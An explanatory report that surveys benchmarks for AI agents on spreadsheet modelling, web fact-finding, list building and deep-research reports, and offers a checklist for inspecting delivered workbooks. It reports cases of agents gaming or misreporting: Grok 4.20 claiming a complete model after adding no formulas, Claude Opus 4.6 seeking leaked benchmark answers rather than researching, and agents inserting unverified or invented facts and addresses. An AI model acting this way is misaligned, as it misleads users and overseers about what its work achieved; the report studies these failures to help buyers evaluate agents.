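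The grader agreed with about 92% of 408 judgments by finance experts. The judgments cover 17 criteria in 24 workbooks, from eight tasks and three agents. This is good evidence that the grader can apply the rubric, but the three agents did not include the newest and strongest in the study, and those agents' mistakes may be harder to spot.

The best scores fell as the tasks became harder. On easy tasks, which don't require deep knowledge of finance, Claude Code led with 92.4. On medium-hard tasks, which recent graduates couldn't do without help from an experienced modeller, Codex led with 72.6. Few of the benchmark's tasks are harder.

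Some workbooks contained correct numbers but were still poor work. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, Anthropic's web-based agent calculated the correct results outside the spreadsheet and pasted them in without formulas. A manager who changed an assumption would see no effect and couldn't trace how the agent had reached a figure. In an extreme case, Claude for Excel pasted in an entire model this way. Agents in Excel did this especially often on hard tasks.

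Another workbook had a wrong formula that happened to give the right number. The agent had to add up four quarters of earnings, but its range was off by one quarter. If a company earns $10 million in each of five quarters, the first four and the last four both add up to $40 million, so the total doesn't reveal the mistake. If it earns $14 million in the fifth quarter instead, the two totals differ by $4 million. The real quarterly figures were close enough that the answer matched, and a program comparing only values would have passed it. The grader found the error because it also examined the formulas.

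*SpreadsheetArena* (2026) ranks 16 models by which of their spreadsheets people prefer, but finance experts found that even highly ranked models didn't reliably follow the profession's practices.

### Newer models and partial credit

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) has 103 tasks, including models of company takeovers and summaries of customer data. Each would take a human expert at least five hours to build from scratch. Vals AI reports scores only for 51 tasks that it keeps private. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1.0 with 76.67%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 75.94%. Fable 5.1 took about half an hour and cost $15.93 per test.

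Each agent does every task twice, and both versions give partial credit, so a score of about 75% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the workbooks were right. In one version, the agent fills in an empty template, and its score is the share of graded cells with the correct value. In the other, it builds the workbook from scratch, and a model checks the result against a rubric. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.8% with the template and 72.6% without it. Vals AI doesn't report how many workbooks were completely right, and it warns against treating high scores as a sign that the work is ready for a client.

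When Claude Fable 5.1 built workbooks from scratch, it passed 89% of the checks on formulas but only 64% of those on numbers. A formula can point to the right cells and still give a wrong answer if one of those cells is wrong. In the off-by-one error, by contrast, a wrong formula gave the right number, so a reviewer needs to check both formulas and numbers. The leading model also did worse on long chains of calculation, such as valuing a company from its future cash flows (70%), than on summaries of customer data (87%), where an error tends to stay in one place.

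Results from early 2026 have quickly become outdated. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked third in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, scored 52.62% here, and its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 75.24% in the same harness. An October 2026 model would therefore probably beat 34.89% on the older benchmark, but the size of the gain can't be estimated from a partial score.

Vals AI has since replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1, which uses GPT-6 Luna instead of GPT 5.4 Mini to apply the rubric. Changing the grader can change scores even if the workbooks stay the same, so a difference in scores between the two versions isn't necessarily progress.

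These benchmarks barely test whether an agent can gather its own information. *SpreadsheetBench 2* supplies the data and blocks internet access. *MBABench* includes the assumptions in the task description and blocks web access for the coding agents because solutions to the competition tasks may be online. Vals AI provides web search, but agents seldom use it because most tasks come with the data. The sales manager who wanted a table of food manufacturers would need an agent that could find the companies first.

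### Whether the laboratories' own harnesses are better

Two of these studies seem to disagree about how much a buyer gains from a commercial product. Yen and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in the laboratories' harnesses than in one the researchers had written themselves. *SpreadsheetBench 2* compared four commercial spreadsheet products with models in its own harness on 30 tasks, and none of the products came out ahead. The best product, Claude for Excel, scored 15.4%.

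Differences between the two home-made harnesses explain much about the results. The *MBABench* harness makes the model write formulas one cell at a time, and Claude Opus 4.6 once needed 3,138 tool calls for a single task. It also stops after 15 rounds. Because it shows the model only recent history, models sometimes rewrote cells they had already filled in. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, the agent can write a short Python program that fills a thousand cells at once, which is much closer to how Codex and Claude Code work.

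A smaller experiment in *SpreadsheetBench 2* supports this explanation. It tested one model, GLM-5, in four harnesses on 50 tasks. GLM-5 scored 15.45% in the paper's own harness and 14.20% in Claude Code, a gap of less than one task. It scored 8.66% in each of two other coding harnesses, Cline and Kilo Code. A well-designed custom harness can apparently match a laboratory's, while a poor one lowers the model's score.

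The word "product" also covers different things in the two studies. The top performers in *MBABench* were mostly general agents that write and run code. Claude and ChatGPT inside Excel, though designed for spreadsheets, did worse than Claude's ordinary web version. *SpreadsheetBench 2* mainly tested products that work inside Excel, and its results for these agree with those of *MBABench*.

Other differences make a precise comparison impossible. One study rewards a readable new workbook, while the other requires an exact repair of an existing one. *MBABench* includes newer models, and one of its commercial agents ran at an effort setting that OpenAI offers only in that product. The sample of 30 tasks is small, and Shortcut, which sells a competing Excel agent, helped create *SpreadsheetBench 2*. Yen and colleagues point out that they can't inspect the laboratories' harnesses, so they can't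 say which features help.

The tools around a model matter. Chi and colleagues raised a small model's score on the original SpreadsheetBench from 12.0% to 23.4% with a better harness, more tools and further training. Sigurðarson credits GRID's engine for much of its agent's success, but he doesn't report a run of the same model without the engine. The safest evidence for a buyer is a test of the exact product and model version on workbooks like their own. An Excel add-in with a laboratory's name on it may not be that laboratory's best spreadsheet agent.

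### What to inspect in a delivered workbook

Suppose the sales manager gives an agent her finished table and asks for a workbook that estimates how much the 50 companies spend on refrigeration. The agent multiplies each company's number of plants by an assumed $30,000 per plant. With 400 plants in all, the total is $12 million. She can check the workbook in this order, starting with problems that would make the later checks pointless:

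1. Open the file in Excel itself and let it recalculate. If Excel offers to repair the file, return it to the agent, because the repair may replace formulas with fixed numbers. Then search every sheet for error values such as #REF!, which means that a formula refers to a cell that no longer exists.

2. Compare the sheets with the request. In *MBABench*, ChatGPT for Excel once built a working model and left the answer sheet empty. The agent's closing message is no substitute for looking: Grok 4.20 reported a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model" after adding no formulas at all.

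3. If the agent edited an existing workbook, compare it with a copy from before the edit. Every changed cell needs a reason, including changes of sign and deleted notes. This is how a reviewer would catch the −0.3 that became 0.3.

4. Check the inputs against their source. The manager should look up some of the plant numbers and make sure that the $30,000 is a yearly figure in the right currency. A wrong input spoils every result that depends on it, even if all the formulas are correct.

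5. Look for typed numbers where there should be formulas. Excel can display the formulas in place of their results, which makes pasted values easy to see. Then change an input: if the manager raises the spending per plant to $33,000, the total should rise to $13.2 million. If it stays at $12 million, the agent has pasted in a number somewhere along the chain.

6. Trace the most important results back through their formulas. Check that each range starts and ends in the right place, that neighbouring cells use the same pattern, and that terms such as "debt" have the meaning the rest of the workbook gives them. To test for an off-by-one error in a copy, put a huge number just outside the period that a total should cover. The total shouldn't move.

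7. Check the layout last. Colours, units and column widths affect how easily other people can use the workbook, and they are also the easiest things to fix once the calculations are right.

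## Finding one hidden fact on the web

BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in April 2025, is the best-known test of whether an agent can find facts for itself, something the workbook tests didn't measure. It has 1,266 questions, each with one short answer somewhere on the public web. The question writers started with a fact and described it through clues that each fit many things but together fit only one. A proposed answer is therefore quick to check, but the clues alone give little indication of what to search for.

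In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty lies in the search. They kept 830 of the questions and built a fixed collection of 100,195 documents that contains the evidence for each. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given the right documents, 14.6% when it had to find them with a keyword search, and 3.9% from memory alone.

In BrowseComp, a model grades each answer against the reference, accepting different wordings but giving no partial credit. In 2025, GPT-5 with Google's search scored 59.9% on Chen and colleagues' version of the test. OpenAI's 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports much higher scores: 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Agents can now find a single well-hidden fact on the web without a person choosing the steps.

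The order of the top three means little because, with 1,266 questions, chance alone could move each score by about 1.5 points either way. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic-centred model, also notes that its BrowseComp scores aren't strictly comparable because the harness differs between models. A score of 100% isn't a realistic target either. Chen and colleagues found a question whose reference answer confuses two people with the same name, and they removed 13 others because the expected answer was ambiguous or several answers were valid.

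### One question, step by step

In one of OpenAI's published examples, the task is to identify a fictional character who sometimes speaks directly to the audience, is known for his humour, and has a backstory in which selfless ascetics help him. He also had a TV show that aired between the 1960s and the 1980s and had fewer than 50 episodes. The answer is Plastic Man, a comic-book hero who can stretch his body into any shape.

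*BrowseComp*, a set of test results from OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many firms' models, includes a failed attempt at this question. The agent used its very small search budget on two broad searches, found many characters who break the fourth wall, and ended without giving an answer.

Searching for one clue at a time tends to turn up misleading results. To make their test harder, Chen and colleagues had a model split each question into about seven simple searches, then added the results to their collection as distractions.

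An agent with more searches could start with the rarest clue, the character's rescue by ascetics, rather than with humor, which many characters share. A page about a comic-book hero would more likely mention "monks" than "ascetics", so the agent could search for funny heroes whom monks rescued. The results might include Plastic Man, along with several heroes who trained with monks but rarely joke. The agent could then fetch a page on Plastic Man's origins and read that monks nursed him back to health when he was a wounded crook. One more search would find his animated series, which began in 1979, and a list of its episodes to count, and the agent could stop once every clue fit.

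If the candidate had not met the requirement for the number of episodes, the agent would have had to drop him and go back to the other heroes. Such reversals use up searches, so the budget matters a great deal.

### What a larger search budget adds

OpenRouter kept the model fixed and varied the number of turns it could take. Here, unlike in Codex, a turn is just one round of searching, which may include more than one query. These are the shares of correct answers with the search engine Perplexity:

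| Model | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns | Cost per question at 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% | $0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% | $0.10 |

Claude Opus 5 has the same knowledge from training at 1 turn as at 25, so that knowledge can't explain a rise of 53 points. Part of the rise may come from having enough turns to finish, because a run that ends without an answer scores zero, as in the Plastic Man example. The rest comes from searching further.

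The turn budget also changes which model scores higher. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by about ten points at one turn, the two are roughly level at five turns, and Claude Opus 5 leads by almost seven points at 25 turns.

OpenRouter also tried something close to a fixed workflow. Its software searched once for the question and passed the results to Claude Opus 5, which couldn't search again. The model got 11% right with the Perplexity search engine and 12% with Exa. It ran at a lower effort setting than in the table, which may account for some of the gap to 89%, but probably not most of it. Letting the model choose its next search makes a very large difference on this kind of question.

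Very hard questions can use far more than 25 turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes runs with limits between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Most questions didn't use the full amount, but the hardest ones did, so accuracy kept rising with the limit. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gained nothing from a higher limit. At the same average number of tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 was 20 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5.

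Runs this long are harder for the harness to handle, because the summary that replaces an overlong history can omit the question. In the Anthropic guide *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API*, Li (2026) recommends telling the model to begin every summary with the full original question. Without this instruction, the agent often asks the user to repeat the question, a response that scores zero.

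### What a better search engine adds

The search engine matters too, though less than the budget. With 25 turns, Claude Opus 5 scored 89.0% with Perplexity, 86.3% with Parallel and 82.2% with Exa. OpenRouter asked between 567 and 820 questions in each of the three Claude runs but only about 100 in some others, so small differences between engines may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, because all their agents searched the same documents. They compared BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with a neural method that ranks them by similarity of meaning. The neural method is more likely to connect "ascetics" with "monks", for example. Switching from BM25 to the neural method raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%, with slightly fewer searches, and Claude Opus 4's from 15.5% to 36.1%. An agent's score therefore depends partly on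 its search engine, which matters to buyers comparing agents.

### How much comes from memory

An agent can also answer correctly by recalling the answer and using the web only to confirm it. Without any search tool, GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions in Chen and colleagues' version of BrowseComp and OpenAI's o3 answered 20%, while no other model exceeded 8%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 and o3 may have seen BrowseComp during training. Small models can rarely do this. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini scored between 0% and 2% without search.

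Two newer tests are designed to stop models from answering from memory. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) has 800 questions about facts that emerged after the models' training. Frontier models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models scored lower on its new questions than on older tests and ranked in a different order.

These scores may be lower because familiarity inflates results on BrowseComp, or because the new questions are harder. An automated system writes the questions in *EvoBrowseComp*, so they may not be as easy or hard as questions written by people. Either way, the sharp drop without web tools shows that the agents were really searching. But a score of about 90% on BrowseComp doesn't mean that an agent will find 90% of the facts that appeared last month.

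Models also use memory to decide where to search. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial research, 26.7% of the web pages that Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on sites that hadn't come up in its earlier searches. It went straight to well-known sources such as the US securities regulator, as an experienced analyst would. These attempts failed more often than those that followed a search result, because the model had invented the address or the site blocked automated visitors.

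### Where searches go wrong

Yu and colleagues examined records of agents' searches, including searches on 100 BrowseComp questions by each of two models. Using the correct answers, GPT-5 labelled the errors in each record. The examples below show how each error might look on the Plastic Man question, with the number of runs out of 100 in which GPT-5 found that error. A run can have more than one error.

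| Error | Example | MiroThinker-30B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring evidence | A result mentions the monks, but the agent moves on | 12 | 2 |
| Relying on snippets | The agent sees Plastic Man in the results but never opens a page about him | 17 | 20 |
| Stopping early | It names the first funny character it finds without checking for a TV show | 4 | 20 |
| Following a useless trail | It reads page after page about the fourth wall in theatre | 9 | 3 |
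| Repeating poor queries | It keeps searching for "funny character who talks to the audience" | 47 | 41 |

Poor queries were the most common problem for both models. The models differed most in persistence. GPT-5-mini often gave up too soon, while MiroThinker-30B, which averaged 47 steps per question, kept going but more often overlooked evidence it had already found. About a quarter of MiroThinker-30B's steps failed for mechanical reasons, most often because it entered a web address into a search tool that expected words or because a site blocked it.

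Yu and colleagues published the study in October 2026 but used weak models, which answered only 17% and 15% of the BrowseComp questions correctly. These models' error rates don't describe agents that answer about 90% correctly. For example, relying on snippets may matter less for a strong model. In OpenRouter's tests, Claude Opus 5 could read only excerpts of the search results and still reached 89%. The error labels also mark poor practice, which doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. On a Chinese search test, the judge found errors in 81 of GPT-5-mini's 100 runs, but the model got 41 answers right. At least 22 of those correct answers therefore came from runs with an error.

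*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced which search results led to later queries and which supported the final answer. The five agents it studied, all older or smaller models, worked in very different ways. On a typical BrowseComp question, MiroThinker made about 100 searches, while an agent built on Qwen3-32B made no more than six.

One study found that agents can mention a clue in a search without using it to reach their answer. Given one correct run and one wrong run by the same agent, guessing that the correct run is the one whose searches mention more of the question's clues would be right about 46% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Counting only clues on the main chain of evidence that leads to the answer would raise this to about 76%. In the wrong runs, agents often checked a clue in a side search that had no bearing on the answer they gave.

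Other agents settled on a candidate too early. One linked a question's clues to a famous musician without any evidence and kept collecting facts about him, even though some of them contradicted the question. The resulting evidence looked well organised but was about the wrong person. Some agents also put unverified facts from memory into their answers. Readers may not notice either problem if they see only a neat explanation with sources, so it helps to check each clue against the answer separately.

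### When the test's answers are online

An agent that searches the live web may find the test itself. Students post exam questions on study sites, and researchers publish the questions they use. Wang and colleagues studied such leaks in June 2026, using medical and scientific questions rather than BrowseComp. They distinguished three types:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include pages that appear to name or host the test.
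- *Question-context leakage*: the agent opens a page with the question's wording or source text, but not the answer.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: the agent opens a page with both the question and its correct answer.

Researchers ran Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent whose every step they could inspect, on 6,803 questions from six tests. A program compared the addresses in the search results with a list of suspicious sites, and measured how much of each question's wording appeared on the pages the agent opened. A page counted as a leak only if a model then judged that it paired the exact question with the correct answer, so a similar practice question about a patient of a different age didn't count. In a check against human labels on one of the tests, every leak the model reported was real, but it missed about one in six of the actual leaks.

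Only explicit answer leakage consistently improved accuracy. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the agent opened a page containing the answer in 39 cases. Its provisional answer was right in 8% of those cases just before it opened the page and in 90% just after. The other two types of leakage sometimes coincided with lower accuracy.

Wang and colleagues estimate that scores were inflated by up to 4%, based on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. That figure matches the gap between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where no suspicious page turned up, 20.8%. The comparison assumes that questions with and without suspicious pages were equally hard. The figure is also probably too high as an estimate of the effect of leaked answers, because the agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the 149 questions,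 which could have added at most 2 points to its score.

Frequent leaks don't necessarily inflate a score by much. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, the agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the rest. If it had done no better on the leaked questions than on the others, its score would have been about 2.5 points lower.

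Google's Gemini Deep Research is a more extreme case, having visited a page that contained both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have raised its score only slightly.

Answers can still leak through a specialised search engine. Valyu Deep Research, which draws on curated sources such as medical papers, had no leaks on MedQA, but on a test whose questions come from medical papers, it found the answers to most of the 100 questions it tried.

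These results don't necessarily apply to BrowseComp. Gemini already knew most of the medical answers, but models get few BrowseComp questions right without search, so almost every leaked answer could add a point the agent wouldn't otherwise have earned. Anthropic has more useful evidence from a direct check of Claude Opus 4.6, which had sometimes looked for the test's answers instead of researching the question.

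In March 2026 Anthropic improved its method for detecting such cases. It found three more in the model's best run as a single agent and marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In another run, one copy of the model divided the work among several others. Anthropic found 11 cases in that run, blocked the leaked pages and reran those questions. The model still got eight of them right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

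The corrections cover only what the first check missed, and Anthropic was checking its own model. Still, they are tiny compared with the improvement since 2025. Leaks would have to supply nearly 400 answers to account for the rise from about 60% to about 90%, so they probably explain little of it. A test could avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

### What an ordinary enquiry lacks

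BrowseComp guarantees that each question has exactly one answer and that the answer is short. Each question also includes the criteria for a correct answer. A person with an ordinary enquiry may have none of these guarantees.

Suppose the sales manager asks an agent which of her 50 food manufacturers will build a new cold store next year. Several may be planning one, or none may be, and a company with a plan may not have announced it. She also hasn't said whether extending an existing store counts. If 25 rounds of searching turn up nothing, the agent can't tell whether to keep looking, whereas on BrowseComp it always should, because every question has an answer on the web.

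The scoring also rewards guessing, because a wrong answer and no answer both get zero. The manager would rather hear that the agent found no reliable evidence than send a salesperson to the wrong company. A BrowseComp score doesn't show how often an agent would tell her that.

The manager could ask how confident the agent is, as BrowseComp does, but that helps only if its confidence matches its accuracy. With their better search method, Chen and colleagues measured an average gap between the two of about 9 percentage points for GPT-5 and 55 for GPT-4.1, so a GPT-4.1 user could have learned almost nothing from a confident reply. If several of the companies are planning cold stores, the manager needs all their names, so the agent must also judge when its list is complete.

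## Collecting complete lists and writing reports

A BrowseComp answer is either right or wrong, but a list can include wrong items, miss right ones, or both. Researchers measure these two errors separately. *Precision* is the share of items on the list that are right, and *recall* is the share of all the right items that are on the list.

Suppose the sales manager asks an agent for every food manufacturer in her region that runs its own cold store. Sixty companies qualify. The agent returns 50 companies, and 45 of them are right:

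$$\text{precision} = \frac{45}{50} = 0.90 \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{45}{60} = 0.75$$

*F1* combines the two into one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.90 \times 0.75}{0.90 + 0.75} \approx 0.82$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An agent that found one correct company and stopped would have perfect precision and a recall of 1/60. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51, but F1 is 0.03. Both agents get a strict score of zero, because neither list is exactly right.

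F1 gives equal weight to wrong and missing companies, but the manager may not. If the agent had returned 80 companies, 56 of them right, precision would be 0.70, recall 0.93 and F1 0.80, slightly worse than before. She might still prefer the longer list, since a wrong company would only waste a phone call, whereas she could lose a customer if a company is missing.

### Why missing records are hard to notice

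She will find the five wrong companies if she looks up the entries on the list, but that won't reveal the 15 missing ones. Checking a random sample of rows therefore lets her estimate precision but not recall.

*Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyst who asks an AI system to summarise the main complaints about a company's products. The system returns a polished paragraph that mentions only minor complaints. The analyst can't tell without redoing part of the work whether the products are good or the system's filter for "complaints" dropped an important set of documents.

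Test designers have the same difficulty. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of agents that receive misleading evidence, requires a defined set of candidates and nearly complete records for any question about a list or a ranking. Without them, nobody could tell whether an item that seemed absent was really missing.

The manager can estimate recall if she has a second list that the agent didn't use, such as the members of a trade association. If 40 members qualify and the agent found 30 of them, its estimated recall is 75%. This is probably too high, since companies that join associations tend to be easier to find on the web. The ten companies the agent missed may be more useful than the percentage. If they are all subsidiaries that trade under another name, for example, she can ask the agent to look for more of those.

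### Tables that must match cell for cell

WideSearch, the table-building test from ByteDance, measures completeness directly. It has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. A task might be to list every launch of a family of rockets, with dates and outcomes. It counts as a success only if the table has every row, no extra rows and the right value in every cell. Wong and colleagues found in August 2025 that most systems had success rates near 0%, and the best reached 5%. People who cross-checked one another's work got close to 100%.

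OpenRouter has since run four newer models on the test. These results are for up to 25 turns with the search engine Perplexity:

| Model | Item F1 | Complete tables | Cost per table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 21.0% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.4% | 22.0% | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 20.0% | $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 20.2% | $2.14 |

*Item F1* is F1 for individual cells. In one of OpenRouter's published runs, the agent had to list the abortion clinics that operated in 2024 within 65 miles of an address in Fresno, California, with each clinic's county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The reference table has six rows of five cells. The agent, which had one turn, found three clinics and gave the wrong Saturday hours for one. Fourteen of its 15 cells were right, so its precision was 14/15, or 93%, and its recall was 14/30, or 47%, which gives the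 F1 of 62.2% that OpenRouter reports. Someone who looked up all three clinics would have found the wrong Saturday hours but had no reason to suspect that half the list was missing.

A stricter partial score, *row F1*, gives credit only for rows that are entirely right. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a paper on training agents for this kind of search, reports it alongside item F1. The agent returned three rows, two of them right, and the reference has six, so row F1 would be about 44%.

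GPT-5.6 Sol completed 21 of 100 tables and averaged 84.0% over all 100, so the other 79 must have averaged about 80%. A typical failure was therefore a mostly correct table, as with the financial models in *SpreadsheetBench 2*. Claude Opus 5 completed about as many tables as the other models, but the rest of its tables averaged only about 60%. Some of these may have been empty or badly formatted, since OpenRouter gives zero to any table its program can't read.

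A larger search budget matters less on WideSearch than on BrowseComp, where GPT-5.6 Sol went from 46% with one turn to 82% with 25. Its item F1 on WideSearch rose only from 79.8% to 84.0%, because the first round of searching finds most of a table. The extra turns also raised the share of complete tables from 13% to 21%. With about 100 tasks, chance could account for some of that rise, but the share also rose with the other three search engines that OpenRouter tried at both budgets with this model.

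As on BrowseComp, OpenRouter's agents read only excerpts of search results, so a full agent that can open pages and run code should do better with the same models. However, the questions are public, so models could score higher by remembering answers. Even so, the rise from 5% in 2025 to more than 20% is good evidence of progress, especially with such limited tools, though nearly four in five tables still have something wrong or missing.

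Lists are even harder to complete when each row takes research of its own to find. The average success rate on *DeepWideSearch*, which tests this combination, was 2.39% in 2025. No newer model has a score on it that can be compared with the WideSearch results above.

### Lists with evidence for every record

A reference table is expensive to make and goes out of date. WANDR, a 500-task test from Perplexity, instead uses a program to check every record an agent submits against the web page the agent cites for it.

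In one task described in a MarkTechPost article, republished by gmagazine, the agent has to find at least 70 US companies that announced a new chief executive or finance chief in March or April 2026. For each company it must supply an authoritative page about the appointment and another about the company's stock-exchange listing, which makes 140 records. The median task requires 245 records. Each record consists of an item, a web address, excerpts from the page and an answer. The grader reopens the page, checks that the excerpts appear on it, and judges whether they support everything the task requires.

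Of the two main scores, *soft F1* gives partial credit to an entry with incomplete evidence, while *hard F1* counts an entry only if every record under it is right. Suppose a task asks for 60 companies with four supporting pages each, and an agent submits 50. For 30 companies all four pages are right, and for the other 20 only three are. Under soft F1 the list counts as $30 + 20 \times 0.75 = 45$ companies, so precision is 45/50, recall is 45/60 and the score is 0.82. Under hard F1 only 30 companies count, and the score falls to 0.55.

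WANDR also defines recall differently, measuring it against the number of entries requested rather than the number that exist. If the task requested 70 entries and 200 companies had changed their leaders that spring, an agent could get full marks with any 70 of them. A high score would show that an agent can assemble a large, well-supported collection, but not that it had found everything, as the manager asked.

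Perplexity ran six commercial systems on all 500 tasks. Its own system came first, with a soft F1 of 0.363 and a hard F1 of 0.133, at $5.20 per task. Anthropic's was second, with 0.249 and 0.072, and none of the others exceeded 0.121 on soft F1 or 0.035 on hard F1. Every system had lower soft recall than soft precision, mainly because it submitted too few entries.

Perplexity sells the winning product, chose the tasks and wrote the grader. It has published the benchmark so that others can run it, but according to the instructions in Perplexity's *WANDR*, the grader fetches pages through Perplexity's own service. A rival could therefore lose credit for a valid page that this service can't open. That seems unlikely to explain the large lead over the lower-ranked systems, but it is a reason to want an independent test.

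Anthropic reports much higher scores for newer models under the name WANDR. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a "relaxed score" of 82.1% for that model, 72.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. The product page doesn't explain what was relaxed, and Perplexity's instructions contain no score of that name.

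The WANDR scores of 36% and 82% should not be read as a rise, because the grading rule alone can change a score considerably. Perplexity's system would have had a soft F1 of 0.531 if the grader had checked only whether it retrieved suitable pages, and not whether the excerpts supported the claims. Effort also affects scores, and at its highest setting the system reached 0.447 under the full rule. Comparing the three Claude models is safer, since they appear under one label and each ran at its highest effort. Claude Fable 5.2's gain of 13.4 points over its predecessor looks like a real improvement at this kind of work, though it is not known how many of its lists would pass the hard rule.

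Some lists can be seen only by filling in a form. A food regulator's register may show nothing until a visitor picks a region and a type of product, and then show 25 entries at a time. An agent that can only search and fetch would receive the empty form. To collect the whole list, an agent would need a browser it can click in, and would have to realise that choosing another region brings up different companies. OpenRouter's WideSearch runs can't measure this ability, because their agents never open a page. WANDR's format also suits such lists poorly, since an entry that appears only after several choices may have no web address of its own to cite.

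### How graders score a report

Many questions call for an explanation or a recommendation, so companies also sell *deep research* agents, which gather material from many sources and write a report with citations. One way to grade such a report is to list its substantive claims and score only those, ignoring the writing. *Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) did this with 100 questions, such as whether anyone had already explored a proposed research idea. OpenAI's system did best, with an average F1 of 0.55.

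Most newer tests use rubrics, which can also cover the reasoning and the advice. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 203 tasks in Chinese and English, including company research, financial analysis, government data and everyday facts. Hired workers wrote the requests. Experts then made the requests more demanding, for instance by adding a cut-off date or a rule about which sources to trust. They also wrote 4,014 rubric criteria, about 20 per task. The annotation took more than 4,500 hours.

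The paper illustrates the criteria with two fictional subscription plans. A report might have to state that Plan A costs $20 a month as of 30 June 2026, name the official pricing page as the source, and explain why the price suits a budget of $25. A model marks each criterion as passed or failed. If $y_r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $w_r$ is the weight that the experts gave criterion $r$, the score for the task is

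$$s = \frac{\sum_r w_r\, y_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. Suppose the price has a weight of 1.0, the source 0.6 and a comparison table 0.4. A report with the right price and a neat table but no source scores $1.4/2.0$, or 70%.

The experts put the verified facts into the criteria so that the grader wouldn't need the web. The grader can therefore check whether a report gives the right price and names the right page, but it doesn't open the page to see whether the price is there.

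To choose the grader, Wang and colleagues compared several models' verdicts with those of human experts on 402 criteria. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts' final verdict 84% of the time, about as often as the experts had initially agreed with each other (they disagreed about 65 criteria). On a report with 20 criteria, the grader would get about three wrong, so its score for a single report is only a rough guide. Averages over 203 tasks are more reliable, provided that the grader doesn't consistently score some agents too high relative to others. In a separate check on 30 tasks, people ranked reports from seven of the agents, and their top four matched the grader's in the same order.

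GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 63.4%, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 56.1%. The other ten agents scored between 34.7% and 49.7%. All twelve used the same harness, with web search, page fetching and code execution. The test ran in August 2026, so it doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or any version of GPT-6.

Even the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged below 50% on 41 of the 203 tasks. Its overall score barely changed between three complete runs of the test, so a few unlucky runs don't explain the low scores, and a buyer can't expect a second attempt to fix them.

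Agents that took more rounds tended to score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 rounds per task, Claude Opus 5 averaged 39, and GLM-5.2, which scored 37.1%, averaged only 11. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much GLM-5.2 would improve if it took as many rounds as GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer reports were less consistently associated with higher scores. Hy4 Preview wrote shorter reports than Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro and scored almost seven points higher.

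Wang and colleagues describe some recurring failures but do not count them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked the user a question before starting. There was no user to reply, so the run ended without a report. In an office, asking first might prevent hours of misdirected work, so this failure is partly a product of the test. Another failure, which is harder to excuse, was writing a fluent summary that left out dates, figures or companies the user had asked for by name.

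The requests may also be unrepresentative, since people who are paid to write questions may not ask what they would ask at work. *DRACO* (2026), another test from Perplexity, contains 100 complex tasks derived from requests that people had made to the company's deep-research service. It is therefore a better sample of what customers want, or at least of what Perplexity's customers ask for. Experts wrote the rubrics, which cover accuracy, completeness and objectivity, and a model applies them. As with WANDR, though, Perplexity chose how to compare its own service with its competitors'.

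### High averages and few acceptable reports

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) directly measured how many of the reports a manager could use, which a score of 63.4% doesn't show. They tested three agents on 70 management-consulting tasks: OpenAI's o3 deep research, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research, and Claude Opus 4.6 with web search.

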